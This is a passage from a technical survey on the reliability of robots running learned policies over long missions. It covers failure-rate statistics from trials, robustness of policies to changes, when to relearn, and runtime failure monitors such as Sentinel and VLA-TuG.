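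Suppose a robot makes one attempt a minute, day and night, for 30 days, which comes to 43,200 attempts. This pace is realistic, since the fastest RL-100 policy folds a box in 41 seconds. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the robot would fail about 130 times, and at 5.8%, about 2,500 times. The true failure rates could be far lower, but the trials cannot rule out rates this high.

For a 90% chance of no failure in the whole month, the failure rate has to be about 2.4 in a million per trial. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million failure-free trials, or 2.3 years of continuous testing with one robot. At these percentages, the test has to last about 28 times as long as the mission, whatever the mission's length. A hundred robots testing in parallel could finish in nine days.

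A large test with a few failures can be better evidence than a small test with none. AGIBOT's robots failed about six times in 64,828 tasks on the tablet production line. The same statistical method gives an upper bound of about 0.02% on their failure rate, roughly one-sixteenth of the bound from RL-100's pooled trials, though AGIBOT's work was simpler and more uniform. A robot with AGIBOT's observed failure rate would still fail about four times in the month.

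The seven hours in the mall add little to the case for a month without failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of running another 720 hours without a failure would be 7/727, or about 1%. An assessor who also knew about the laboratory trials could reasonably be more optimistic, but mainly because of those trials.

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment or operators or belong to one continuous run. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, raises the same problem for jobs that start from whatever state the previous job left behind. It recommends treating whole runs as the unit of evidence, or allowing for the dependence between jobs. RL-100's trials fall into 15 combinations of task and version. In the extreme case, where a shared condition such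 as the lighting or a fresh calibration decided the outcome of every trial in a combination, there would be only 15 independent observations and the bound would rise from 0.3% to 18%.

### When the count starts again

The calculations also assume that nothing important changes. A machine's reliability, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, is always its reliability in a particular environment. RL-100's own tests illustrate this. Lei and colleagues changed the conditions without retraining the policies, and average success fell from 100% to 90%:

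| Change, with no retraining | Success |
|---|---|
| Different surface under the block | 100% |
| Different surface for the curling stone | 100% |
| Water in the cup instead of nuts | 90% |
| Box of a new shape, at an awkward angle | 90% |
| Towel of a new shape | 80% |
| Other objects lying around the block | 80% |

The policies did better when people pulled, pushed or tapped the objects during the task, succeeding 96% of the time on average. These results are impressive for unfamiliar conditions. But when the only change was some clutter on the table, the policies failed 20% of the time, almost seventy times the pooled bound from the original trials.

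Relearning also restarts the count, because the new policy has no record of its own. For three larger changes, the team trained the policies for another one to three hours. Success reached 100% with a different towel and with the bowling pins in reverse order, but only 60% with a new container for pouring. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with repairs to software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure.

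A robot that has to adapt to significant changes in its surroundings every month never gets the 2.3 years of unchanged operation needed to show that it can probably survive one month. A robot running a frozen policy in a stable factory can accumulate those years, but it has little need to relearn.

One way around the problem is to test the learning method instead of each policy, counting every relearning as one trial. The method stays the same, so its record can grow. Littlewood and Strigini considered this approach for software development methods. With no prior knowledge of the success rate, the expected chance that the next use succeeds after *n* successes in *n* uses is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). RL-100's method worked on all eight tasks, so its expected chance of success on a ninth is 90%, if that task is similar. The new container suggests that even this may be optimistic.

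### Testing for very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced these limits long before robots could learn household tasks. Critical systems in airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation just to have a 50% chance that the next billion hours would also be failure-free.

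Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because the faults that show up often are removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

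A robot's month of work is a much easier target than aircraft-level safety. A failure rate of 2.4 in a million per minute is about 1.5 in ten thousand per hour, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability. A company with a fleet and a frozen policy could test for it. The classic results show that testing cannot establish aircraft-level safety, which matters for robots that could kill people, but some useful claims about robots can still be tested.

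Simulation can make testing faster. Butler and Finelli calculated that very slow systems become testable if each test runs much faster than real time, and a robot that makes one decision a minute is slow by a computer's standards. But the simulator may be inaccurate. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but add that confidence in the test equipment limits confidence in the results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a method that combines real and simulated trials. The method reduces the number of real trials by up to a quarter when the real and simulated results agree closely, and not at all when they are unrelated.

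Assessors can also carry over some evidence from before a change. Zhao and colleagues developed a method for assessors with only partial prior knowledge, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. It uses whichever prior belief consistent with that knowledge gives the most pessimistic answer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car that has operated safely through the winter and is about to operate in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

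That is a modest saving, and it depends on conditions being no worse and the car staying the same. After a significant change, conditions are worse, and a robot that relearns has changed too. The method is most useful for mild changes, where the old policy probably still works.

A more promising idea is to keep part of the system fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while its learned policy changes, if a simple, separate safety system catches most of the dangerous errors. Engineers can check such a system by conventional means and keep adding to its operating record when the policy changes. Zhao and colleagues call the constant rate only a first approximation, because a new policy makes different errors and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

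Operators can also extend their trust in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that an aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights after perhaps a thousand test flights. Nobody can show at the start that every flight will be safe. Regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when the fleet is small, and flights in those months then provide evidence for the next six. A robot could likewise spend its first months within easy reach of a repair crew, but a lone robot on another planet has no trial period and no fleet to learn from.

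### Zero failures, or few enough

A robot can be persistently autonomous even if it sometimes fails at its task. If it makes one-minute attempts for a month and fails 130 times, but notices each failure and tries again, it loses a little over two hours, or 0.3% of its working time, which few operators would mind.

Irreversible failures are different because a single one may end the mission. The usual standard for them is still a low probability, not zero. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if aircraft meet the requirement of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since aviation accepts this risk for failures that kill people, it would be odd to require zero risk for a robot that might get stuck on the seabed.

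Some operators can accept much higher risks. If a mission needs eight robots and the operator sends ten, each with a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that at least eight survive is almost 99%. But this assumes the losses are independent, and robots that run the same policy may all fail in the same situation. Researchers found that even programs written by separate teams for the same job tended to fail together, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them.

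An operator can also reduce the share of failures that do lasting damage. Slower movements, softer grippers and a good fallback policy could all help. If a robot fails on 0.3% of attempts but only one failure in a thousand is irreversible, it has about an 88% chance of going a month without an irreversible failure. That is close to the 90% that would otherwise require an almost perfect policy. Showing that the share is so low would still take about 3,000 observed failures, none of them irreversible. A robot practising under supervision may fail that many times, but when supervisors step in to prevent damage, its failures look milder than they would be without help.

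Zhou and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee zero failures after a significant change, but aircraft makers cannot guarantee that either. An operator needs a credible upper limit on the risk of irreversible failure, including during relearning. For a robot that relearns fifty times to have a 90% chance of avoiding any irreversible failure, the risk per relearning must be no more than about 0.2%. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1,400 relearnings without an irreversible failure, under conditions like those of the mission.

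## How learned policies fare when the situation changes

A robot needs to relearn only when it meets a change its current policy can't handle, so how often it relearns on a long mission depends on how much change the policy can cope with. In simulated tests in 2026, ordinary events such as an object or a camera moving made robot arms fail at many tasks they could otherwise complete. Yet some walking and flying robots have kept going with heavy loads and weakened rotors without relearning. How well a policy copes with change depends a lot on what its training covered.

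### Kinds of change

Changes can affect different parts of a robot's situation, and each kind can be sudden or gradual.

| What changes | Sudden example | Gradual example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's body | A rotor blade breaks | Tyres wear smooth |
| The dynamics, meaning how things move in response to the robot's actions | Somebody spills oil on the floor | A muddy lawn dries out over the summer |
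| The sensors | A knock turns the camera | Dust builds up on the lens |
| The layout | Somebody moves the object the robot is reaching for | Hedges grow over a path |
| The task | The owner wants parcels left at another door | Customers come to expect faster delivery |

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by how they affect the policy's inputs and the correct actions. A change is visual if the camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would act differently. A new tablecloth is only a visual change, because the right movements stay the same. A carrot that looks the same but weighs more is only a behavioural change, and the robot cannot see the difference in advance.

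A change is significant if it defeats the current policy, and that depends on more than the size of the change. Suppose heavy rain turns the parcel robot's lawn into a swamp. A policy that always takes the paved path still works, whereas a policy that always takes the lawn may be useless after even a light shower. A policy that uses the moisture sensor copes with both, because it already contains the right response to a wet lawn, so the robot can change its behaviour without changing its policy. Significance also depends on whether the owner minds late parcels.

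Training can fail to cover a change in two ways. The change may go beyond the range used in training, as when a robot trained only with 3-kilogram loads has to carry 15 kilograms. Or it may involve something that never varied in training, such as the delay in a sensor's signal.

### Changes in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well fourteen learned policies for robot arms cope with a change in the middle of a task. Eight were vision-language-action models, five were models that also learn to predict what will happen next, and one was a hybrid. Neither of the two main designs was consistently better.

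Each policy attempted the same 8,000 cases twice in simulation, once undisturbed and once with one lasting change partway through. In the second run, the simulator started from the same state and replayed the same actions until the gripper came within 18 centimetres of the relevant object. It then made the change, and the policy had to continue from there. Because the two runs were identical up to that point, chance differences before the change cannot explain a difference in outcome.

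Every policy did worse when something changed. Success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and each policy failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it completed without the change. The SmolVLA policy had the smallest drop in points but lost the largest share of its successes, because it completed only 26.1% of tasks when nothing changed. MolmoAct2, the most successful policy, completed 80.3% of tasks without a change and 66.9% with one.

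There were eight types of change, with 1,000 cases each. The table shows how many percentage points of success the policies lost.

| Change during the task | Median loss | Range across the fourteen policies |
|---|---|---|
| The target object moves | 40.7 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| The camera shifts | 29.4 | gain of 0.9 to loss of 55.9 |
| Noise and blank patches appear in the images | 27.0 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
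| The destination moves | 24.8 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 12.7 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| An obstacle appears near the target | 4.4 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| The colours change | 2.6 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
| The lighting changes | 0.6 | gain of 0.7 to loss of 7.6 |

Moving the target reduced performance the most for eleven of the fourteen policies. The small loss from obstacles may be misleading, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure safety. A robot that knocked the obstacle aside and finished the task would still have counted as a success.

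Whether a change is significant depends on the policy, as the ranges show. The same camera shifts lowered the score of one policy, X-VLA, by 55.9 points and slightly raised that of another, HiMem-WAM. New colours lowered one policy's score by 24.4 points and no other policy's by more than 5.5.

Average losses also understate how many tasks a change disrupts. MolmoAct2's 8,000 pairs of runs came out as follows:

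| | Succeeded with the change | Failed with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the change | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Failed without the change | 264 | 1,309 |

The policy failed 1,336 tasks that it could otherwise complete, about one in five. It also completed 264 that it otherwise failed, perhaps because a new position or view happened to suit it better. The net drop was 13.4 points, but an owner who relied on the tasks that used to work would notice the 1,336 losses rather than the net drop.

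### Slow reactions and missing skills

One possible explanation is that the policies react too slowly. They usually predict several actions at once and carry them out before taking in a new image, so after a change the arm may continue with movements that suited the old scene. Zhang and colleagues counted these outdated actions for six policies and found an average of 2 to 7.5 per event.

A further test, using 800 of the cases, varied how often four of the policies received a new image. In all 18 settings, success was still 11 to 23 points lower when something changed. X-VLA did much worse with more frequent images. When something changed, it completed 39.2% of the tasks with a new image every 16 actions, but only 10.8% with one every two.

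Another experiment applied the camera shift before the task began, so that there was no surprise to react to.

| Policy | Original view throughout | Camera shifts during the task | Camera shifted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 72.6% | 68.8% |

All three policies did worse when the camera was shifted from the start than when it moved partway through the task, probably because they had lost the chance to make progress in the familiar view. If surprise were the main problem, they should have done better. X-VLA mostly lacked the skill to work from the new angle, which reacting faster would not fix.

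Timing still mattered in 84 cases, where a policy succeeded with either view throughout but failed when the view changed partway. Outdated actions cannot explain all of these failures, because in 13 of them the policy had no such actions left to carry out.

Results from weaker camera shifts suggest how gradual change might affect a policy. X-VLA succeeded 36.0% of the time when the camera started at a quarter of the full shift, 7.0% at half, and 1.3% at the full shift. If a camera mount slowly worked loose, the policy's success rate would presumably fall gradually too, and the owner would have to decide how large a loss was significant.

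### How far the LIBERO-MAX results reach

LIBERO-MAX is strong evidence that some changes make the current policy fail, but the changes it tested were simulated and abrupt. Zhang and colleagues checked by computer that objects stayed visible and within reach, but they had not finished a human check that every changed task was still possible, so some of the failures may have been unavoidable. They also kept the instruction the same, so they did not test changes of task. Gao and colleagues did, in a study with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, and found that open-source vision-language-action models often struggled when the instruction changed.

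The fourteen policies were frozen, so the results do not show how well a robot could relearn. The policies had also learned mostly by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of successful behaviour, rather than by reinforcement learning, so the results concern learned policies in general. Reinforcement learning does not automatically remove the weakness, since the RL-100 policies used it and also became less reliable when conditions changed.

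Some losses can be reduced without relearning. Zhang and colleagues left the X-VLA policy unchanged but added a simple program that cleaned up noisy images before the policy received them. On 300 cases in which noise appeared, success rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

### Training for change in advance

If a policy practises with enough variation in simulation, a later change may not be new to it. The standard way to add this variation is *domain randomization*, in which the simulator randomly chooses the properties of the robot and its surroundings for each practice run. A policy then earns a high average reward only if it works across the whole range of these properties.

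*RPL* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk over difficult ground, randomizes conditions within typical ranges. The friction coefficient varies from 0.5 to 1.25, the body carries up to 3 kilograms of extra weight, commands arrive up to 20 milliseconds late, and the depth cameras tilt by up to 3 degrees. Developers also randomize properties they know are troublesome. The ankle mechanism of the humanoid Atlas R1 tends to stick, so *HuMBLE* (2026) varied the friction in the robot's joints.

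A policy that has to suit every condition may suit none of them well. Suppose the parcel robot has no moisture sensor and the lawn is wet on half of its trips. Crossing the lawn then earns an average reward of (−50 − 168)/2 = −109, compared with −90 for the path. The robot does best by taking the path every time, which wastes 40 seconds on each dry trip.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, found an extreme case of this caution. They simulated a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms and loaded it with another 15. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms completed only 3% of its ten-second walking tests. A policy trained with loads of up to 20 kilograms kept the robot balanced, but did so by making it crouch and walk on its knees. Dai and colleagues wanted upright walking, so they scored every one of these tests as a failure, although this gait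 might be good enough for an owner who only needed the robot to get home.

### Inferring hidden conditions from movement

A robot can be less cautious if it can work out which conditions it is in. The parcel robot could drive a metre onto the lawn and measure how much its wheels slip. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed an influential version of this idea for a four-legged robot, called rapid motor adaptation. It has two stages of training, both in simulation:

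1. A policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning while the simulator supplies the true friction, load, motor strength and terrain height. A small network compresses this information into eight numbers, which the policy uses when it chooses its actions.
2. Another network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. This works because the same command produces a different movement on ice than on concrete.

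On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second. The rule that turns sensor readings into actions takes recent movement into account but does not change, so the robot relearns nothing.

The robot, which weighed 12 kilograms and had no camera, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. It walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although its training had included no stairs. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues measured a success rate of 73.5% for its policy, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization and 76.2% for one that received the true conditions.

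Recent results are stronger. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, trained a policy to fly a four-rotor drone through a series of waypoints when one rotor had lost up to 50% of its thrust. They compared this policy with two others on 100 simulated courses, one trained only on a fully working drone and one trained with domain randomization.

| Thrust lost by one rotor | Trained on a healthy drone | Domain randomization | Infers the fault in flight |
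|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | more than 96% | nearly 100% |
| 45% | 11% | more than 96% | nearly 100% |
| 60% (beyond the training range) | 0% | 31% | more than 70% |

They also fitted a real drone with undersized propellers, and it completed both test courses with each one, including one that reduced a rotor's thrust by about 70%. They then tested changes in mass by attaching magnets to the drone between runs, while it was still in the air. It flew the same course at 330, 440 and 550 grams, although training had only covered masses up to 500 grams. They made only a few flights, in a laboratory where a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

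One small policy can control very different drones. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained a single network with 2,084 parameters to imitate all 1,000 policies. With no further training, the network flew ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, adapting to each within milliseconds. It also kept a drone stable with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers, a combination that never occurred in training.

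In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy with a much longer memory on thousands of randomly generated walking and wheeled robots. In simulation, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal on models of ten commercial and research robots it had not trained on. This was close to the 0.99 scored by policies trained for each robot. When they locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, the policy adapted to walk on the other three legs.

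LocoFormer sometimes falls before it adapts. Its parameters are fixed, but its memory lasts from one attempt to the next, so it can use early falls to do better later.

### Inside and outside the training range

These policies are good evidence that a robot can handle some large changes without relearning, as long as the changes fall within the range of conditions it was trained on. For example, a suitable policy can cope with a drone losing nearly half of one rotor's thrust.

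Even there, the evidence is only a measured success rate. A policy that completed all 100 of 100 test courses could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. The estimate of the conditions can also be wrong. Dai and colleagues estimated the load and friction from 30 minutes of recorded movement and trained a policy to match. With the heavy load, this policy succeeded in 96% of tests. On slippery ground, the estimated friction coefficient was 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy failed every test.

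Beyond the training range, results are often good but hard to predict. The domain-randomized drone policy fell from above 96% to 31% when the thrust loss rose from 45% to 60%. RAPTOR's policy kept a simulated drone under control even though its thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training, but the drone's height was noticeably wrong. Some of the real drones bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They concluded that such differences in the surrounding software and electronics mattered much more than errors in a drone's physical properties. This is awkward for designers because, although they can easily widen the range of a property they already vary in training, they can't include a delay they haven't thought of.

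Recent movement also reveals only changes that affect how the robot moves, such as a slippery floor or a weak motor. AGIBOT's cleaning robot could not have learned from it what to do about a full rubbish bin, and a delivery robot would not learn from it that its owner has moved house. The best results come from walking and flying, where a simulator can represent many of the important changes with a few numbers such as mass, friction and thrust. Rooms, objects and people's wishes vary in far more ways.

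*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that a frozen policy can rely only on its training, even when that training did not cover a change. Relearning can do better in such cases. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a real drone needed only two or three policy updates to compensate for wind that its training had not included. Dai and colleagues used 30 minutes of data from their real robot under each new condition to improve its policy in a learned simulation. The original policy had failed all five trials with a load and all five on an oiled surface. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. But the robot had to collect the data while it was overloaded or slipping, and Dai and colleagues list safer data collection as future work.

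Broad training therefore helps a long-running robot mainly by making relearning rarer. A robot that relearns fifty times has a 90% chance of avoiding irreversible failure if the risk is 0.2% each time. If broad training reduces the fifty relearnings to five, the robot has the same chance even with a 2% risk each time. The remaining relearnings may be riskier than average, though, because they follow changes that the designers did not foresee or could not simulate.

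## Detecting a change and deciding whether to relearn

Relearning by trial and error is hazardous, so a robot should do it only when a change leaves its current policy inadequate. If it does not relearn then, it may keep failing.

Companies face a milder version of this choice with ordinary prediction software. The conventional approach is to retrain a model whenever the incoming data shift substantially. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the schedule should depend on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well future models are likely to perform. An outdated model may also matter little. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a model that misclassifies some new data, but only data far from anything its users ask about. Similarly, the parcel robot's policy may be wrong about a corner of the yard where it never drives.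 Retraining software mostly takes computing time and data, but a robot that relearns by trial and error can also break an arm in the process.

### The self-reflective strategy

The 2019 strategy of Zhou and colleagues is based on this idea. They point out that safe learning methods assume the robot should be learning, when its old policy may still work or even still be the best one. They argue that people tend not to change their behaviour while they are satisfied with the results. In the dissertation that followed from this work, Zhou puts the decision whether to learn at the top level of the robot's control system, above methods for preventing and recovering from failures.

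The simulated drone weighs 2 kilograms without its arm. It has to hover in place while the arm swings an object from one position to another. The drone starts with a policy designed for a 0.1-kilogram object and then has to carry heavier ones.

The strategy has three steps. It begins with a "necessity" score, which measures how badly the current policy is coping:

score = sigmoid[(roll − 60°) + (pitch − 60°) + (shift − 0.15 m) + (0.01 m ÷ arm movement)]

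Roll and pitch are the drone's sideways and forward tilt, and the shift is how far its centre of gravity has moved. The software scales the terms so that it can add degrees to metres. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Sums of −2, 0 and 2 give 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. If the arm barely moves, the last term becomes very large and the score approaches 1.

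If the score is 0.5 or less, the drone keeps its policy. The table shows the scores for five loads, along with a variant that allows the centre of gravity to shift by only 0.05 metres.

| Load | Score | Score with the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 kg | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 kg | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 kg | 1 | 1 |

With the normal limit, only the two heaviest loads trigger relearning. The original policy could not move the 0.3-kilogram object at all, so its score is 1.

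The drone then relearns by *approximate value iteration*. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from there onwards. Value iteration repeatedly replaces each state's value with a better estimate:

new value = reward + γ × expected value of the next state, under the best action

A drone can be in too many states to list, so the approximate version estimates the value from four numbers: the displacement and speed of both the drone and the tip of its arm. The policy picks the action with the highest expected value. A higher necessity score also raises the limit on practice attempts, or episodes. The limit is 10,000 × (1 + 2 × score), which comes to 26,800 for the 0.25-kilogram load.

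The last step is deciding when to stop learning. The software combines the errors in position, angle and settling time into one number, and stops learning as soon as that number falls below 0.7. A better policy may exist, but the drone would have to risk more failures to find it. For the 0.25-kilogram load, learning stopped after 20,336 episodes. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.6, it took 27,482 episodes.

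Ten thousand simulated episodes took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer. The designers wanted the load to settle in ten seconds. If each attempt on a real drone lasted that long, 20,336 attempts would take more than two days of continuous flying.

### Most of the benefit comes from not learning

Zhou and colleagues increased the drone's load in four steps and compared their strategy with relearning every time. They counted a failure when the drone tilted by more than 60 degrees or strayed too far from its goal.

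| Change of load | Failures, always relearning | Episodes, always relearning | Failures, self-reflective strategy | Episodes, self-reflective strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.15 kg | 3,549 | 21,448 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 kg | 4,356 | 25,633 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 kg | 5,013 | 28,702 | 3,208 | 20,336 |
| 0.25 to 0.3 kg | 5,482 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18,400 | 105,783 | 3,208 | 20,336 |

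The strategy cut failures by 83%. It relearned only once, because the policy it learned for 0.25 kilograms also worked for 0.3 kilograms. About 88% of the reduction came from not relearning after three changes, and the rest came from ending its one relearning early.

While it was learning, the drone was hardly any safer than the one that always relearned, failing in 15.8% of episodes compared with 17.4%. The strategy lets a robot experiment less often, but does little to make each experiment safer.

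For a drone without a repair crew, 3,208 failures is far too many. If just one in a thousand were irreversible, the drone would have about a 4% chance of getting through the relearning intact. To have a 90% chance of surviving fifty relearnings, it would have to keep the risk of each one to 0.2%, which means no more than about one failure in 1.6 million could be irreversible. Some of the counted failures may have been only slight wobbles, because the penalty for flying too low starts at exactly the height where the drone has to hover. But a real drone that tilted by more than 60 degrees so close to the ground would probably crash.

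Zhou and colleagues propose adding safe learning methods, which would address the part of the problem that their strategy barely addresses. They acknowledge that the strategy lacks a guarantee and that engineers have to choose the criteria by hand for each type of drone. All the results come from simulation, and the team left tests on a physical drone for later.

### What the score misses

The decision for the 0.2-kilogram load depended heavily on those hand-made criteria. The load scored 0.41, so the drone kept its policy, although the arm overshot its target by a wide margin, took a long time to settle and was close to instability. Either the stricter limit or a threshold of 0.3 would have triggered relearning. Keeping the policy was defensible, since the drone that always relearned failed 4,356 times at this step, but it left little margin for a gust of wind or a slightly heavier object.

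The score can also trigger relearning for a problem the robot has already solved. After the drone adapted to a 0.25-kilogram load, Zhou and colleagues tested all five loads again, from lightest to heaviest, and got scores of 0.95, 0.48, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.19. The drone would now relearn for its original 0.1-kilogram object because the new policy is too forceful for it. A drone that alternated between light and heavy objects might relearn at every swap. Keeping the old policy and switching back to it would be much safer.

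The score may also come too late. It depends on how the drone behaves under the new load, so the drone has to lift the object before it can detect that its policy can't handle the load. The score uses the same 60-degree tilt limit that defines a failure, so if tilt is the only symptom, the drone may already have failed by the time the score reaches 0.5.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unmanageable

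Many newer policies work from camera images, and a few limits can't separate good images from bad ones. Engineers therefore use a *runtime monitor*, a program that tracks a running policy and signals when it is likely to fail. Monitors differ mainly in what they track.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes the recent method most similar to the 2019 strategy. The robot has a learned model that predicts its next observations and rewards. The software registers a change when the error in either prediction is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It checks both because rewards can be rare or delayed, and an error in predicting observations does not show whether the change affects the task.

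This removes the need for hand-written limits on tilt and balance, but engineers still have to choose a threshold. If the prediction errors were independent and normally distributed, about one reading in 370 would fall more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. For a robot that took one reading a second, that would happen roughly every six minutes. A threshold that looks strict in a short experiment can therefore cause many false alarms on a long mission.

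Monitors that react to anything unfamiliar have a worse problem, because a policy often works in unfamiliar conditions. A change of lighting hardly affected most of the policies in the LIBERO-MAX tests, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a trigger for replanning must depend on whether a change is relevant to the task. In a simulation in Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), two robot arms had to close the lids of boxes whose sizes differed from those in training. Their policy succeeded 41% of the time, but three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the scene was raised an alarm in every successful run. A robot that relearned in response to such alarms would put itself at risk even when its policy was working.

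### Sentinel

Sentinel, a monitor Agia and colleagues first published in 2024, tracks the policy's behaviour instead. It combines two detectors, each for a different kind of failure.

One method checks whether successive plans agree. A typical policy in the tests plans 16 movements, carries out the first eight and then makes a new plan. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so they should be similar. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may well hit it.

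These policies choose at random among several good ways to do a task, so comparing just two plans would be misleading. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of possible plans each time, measures the statistical distance between each batch and the previous one, and adds up these distances over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful calibration runs stay below. Engineers can set this threshold without any examples of failure. It guarantees that at most about 5% of successful runs will trigger a false alarm, provided that conditions match those of the calibration runs. Sentinel can't offer a similar guarantee that it will catch failures, because that would require data from failed runs.

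A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by confidently putting an object down in the wrong place. For such cases, Sentinel sends a video of the attempt so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model also receives a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is still on course. A single image was not enough in the box test, where GPT-4o judged every run a failure when it saw only the latest image.

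| Test | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures (simulated) | Plan consistency alone | 99% | 6% |
| | Sentinel | 100% | 13% |
| Failures to make progress (two simulated tasks) | Plan consistency alone | 44% | not stated |
| | Sentinel | 93% | 7 points higher than with plan consistency alone |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real robot) | Plan consistency alone | 80% | 10% |
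| | Vision-language model alone | 90% | 0% |
| | Sentinel | 100% | 10% |

The two detectors complement each other. The real-robot result is encouraging but rests on only ten failed runs and ten successful ones. Catching all ten failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

The quality of the calibration runs also matters. If the robot damages a box while closing it and engineers include that run as a success, the monitor will treat similar behaviour as normal. Another problem for a long-running robot is that its calibration runs come from before the change.

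### A monitor that reads the policy's internal signals

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent monitor, VLA-TuG. It uses a small neural network trained to turn the signals inside a vision-language-action model into a failure score and a predicted type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. The monitor adds about a tenth of a millisecond to each decision.

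They trained the monitor only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. They reasoned that including what happens afterwards would teach it to recognise a dropped bowl instead of the moments before a drop. Other ways of labelling the same runs made early detection 24% to 50% worse on their largest benchmark.

Engineers can set a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must flag by the time the mistake becomes apparent. If the calibration runs do not support both targets, the method returns no threshold. At several settings, it returned none in half of the 14 experiments. In the experiments that yielded a threshold, the results on unfamiliar tasks were as follows.

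| Target for false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| 40% | 43.3% | 66.6% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

On familiar tasks, the 20% setting produced 10.4% false alarms and flagged 58.1% of failures in time. Both targets held in every experiment on these tasks, but their proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The assurance is therefore weakest after a significant change, when reliable failure detection is most important.

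### Missed changes and needless relearning

Every monitor has to trade false alarms against missed failures. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) show this trade-off in *ReAP* with a two-part monitor. One part judges the current camera image, and the other predicts where the robot's next planned movements will lead. They tested the monitor on 150 simulated runs of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which failed in 75 of them. When either part could trigger an alarm, the monitor caught 62 failures and raised 21 false alarms. When both parts had to agree, it caught 41 failures and raised six false alarms.

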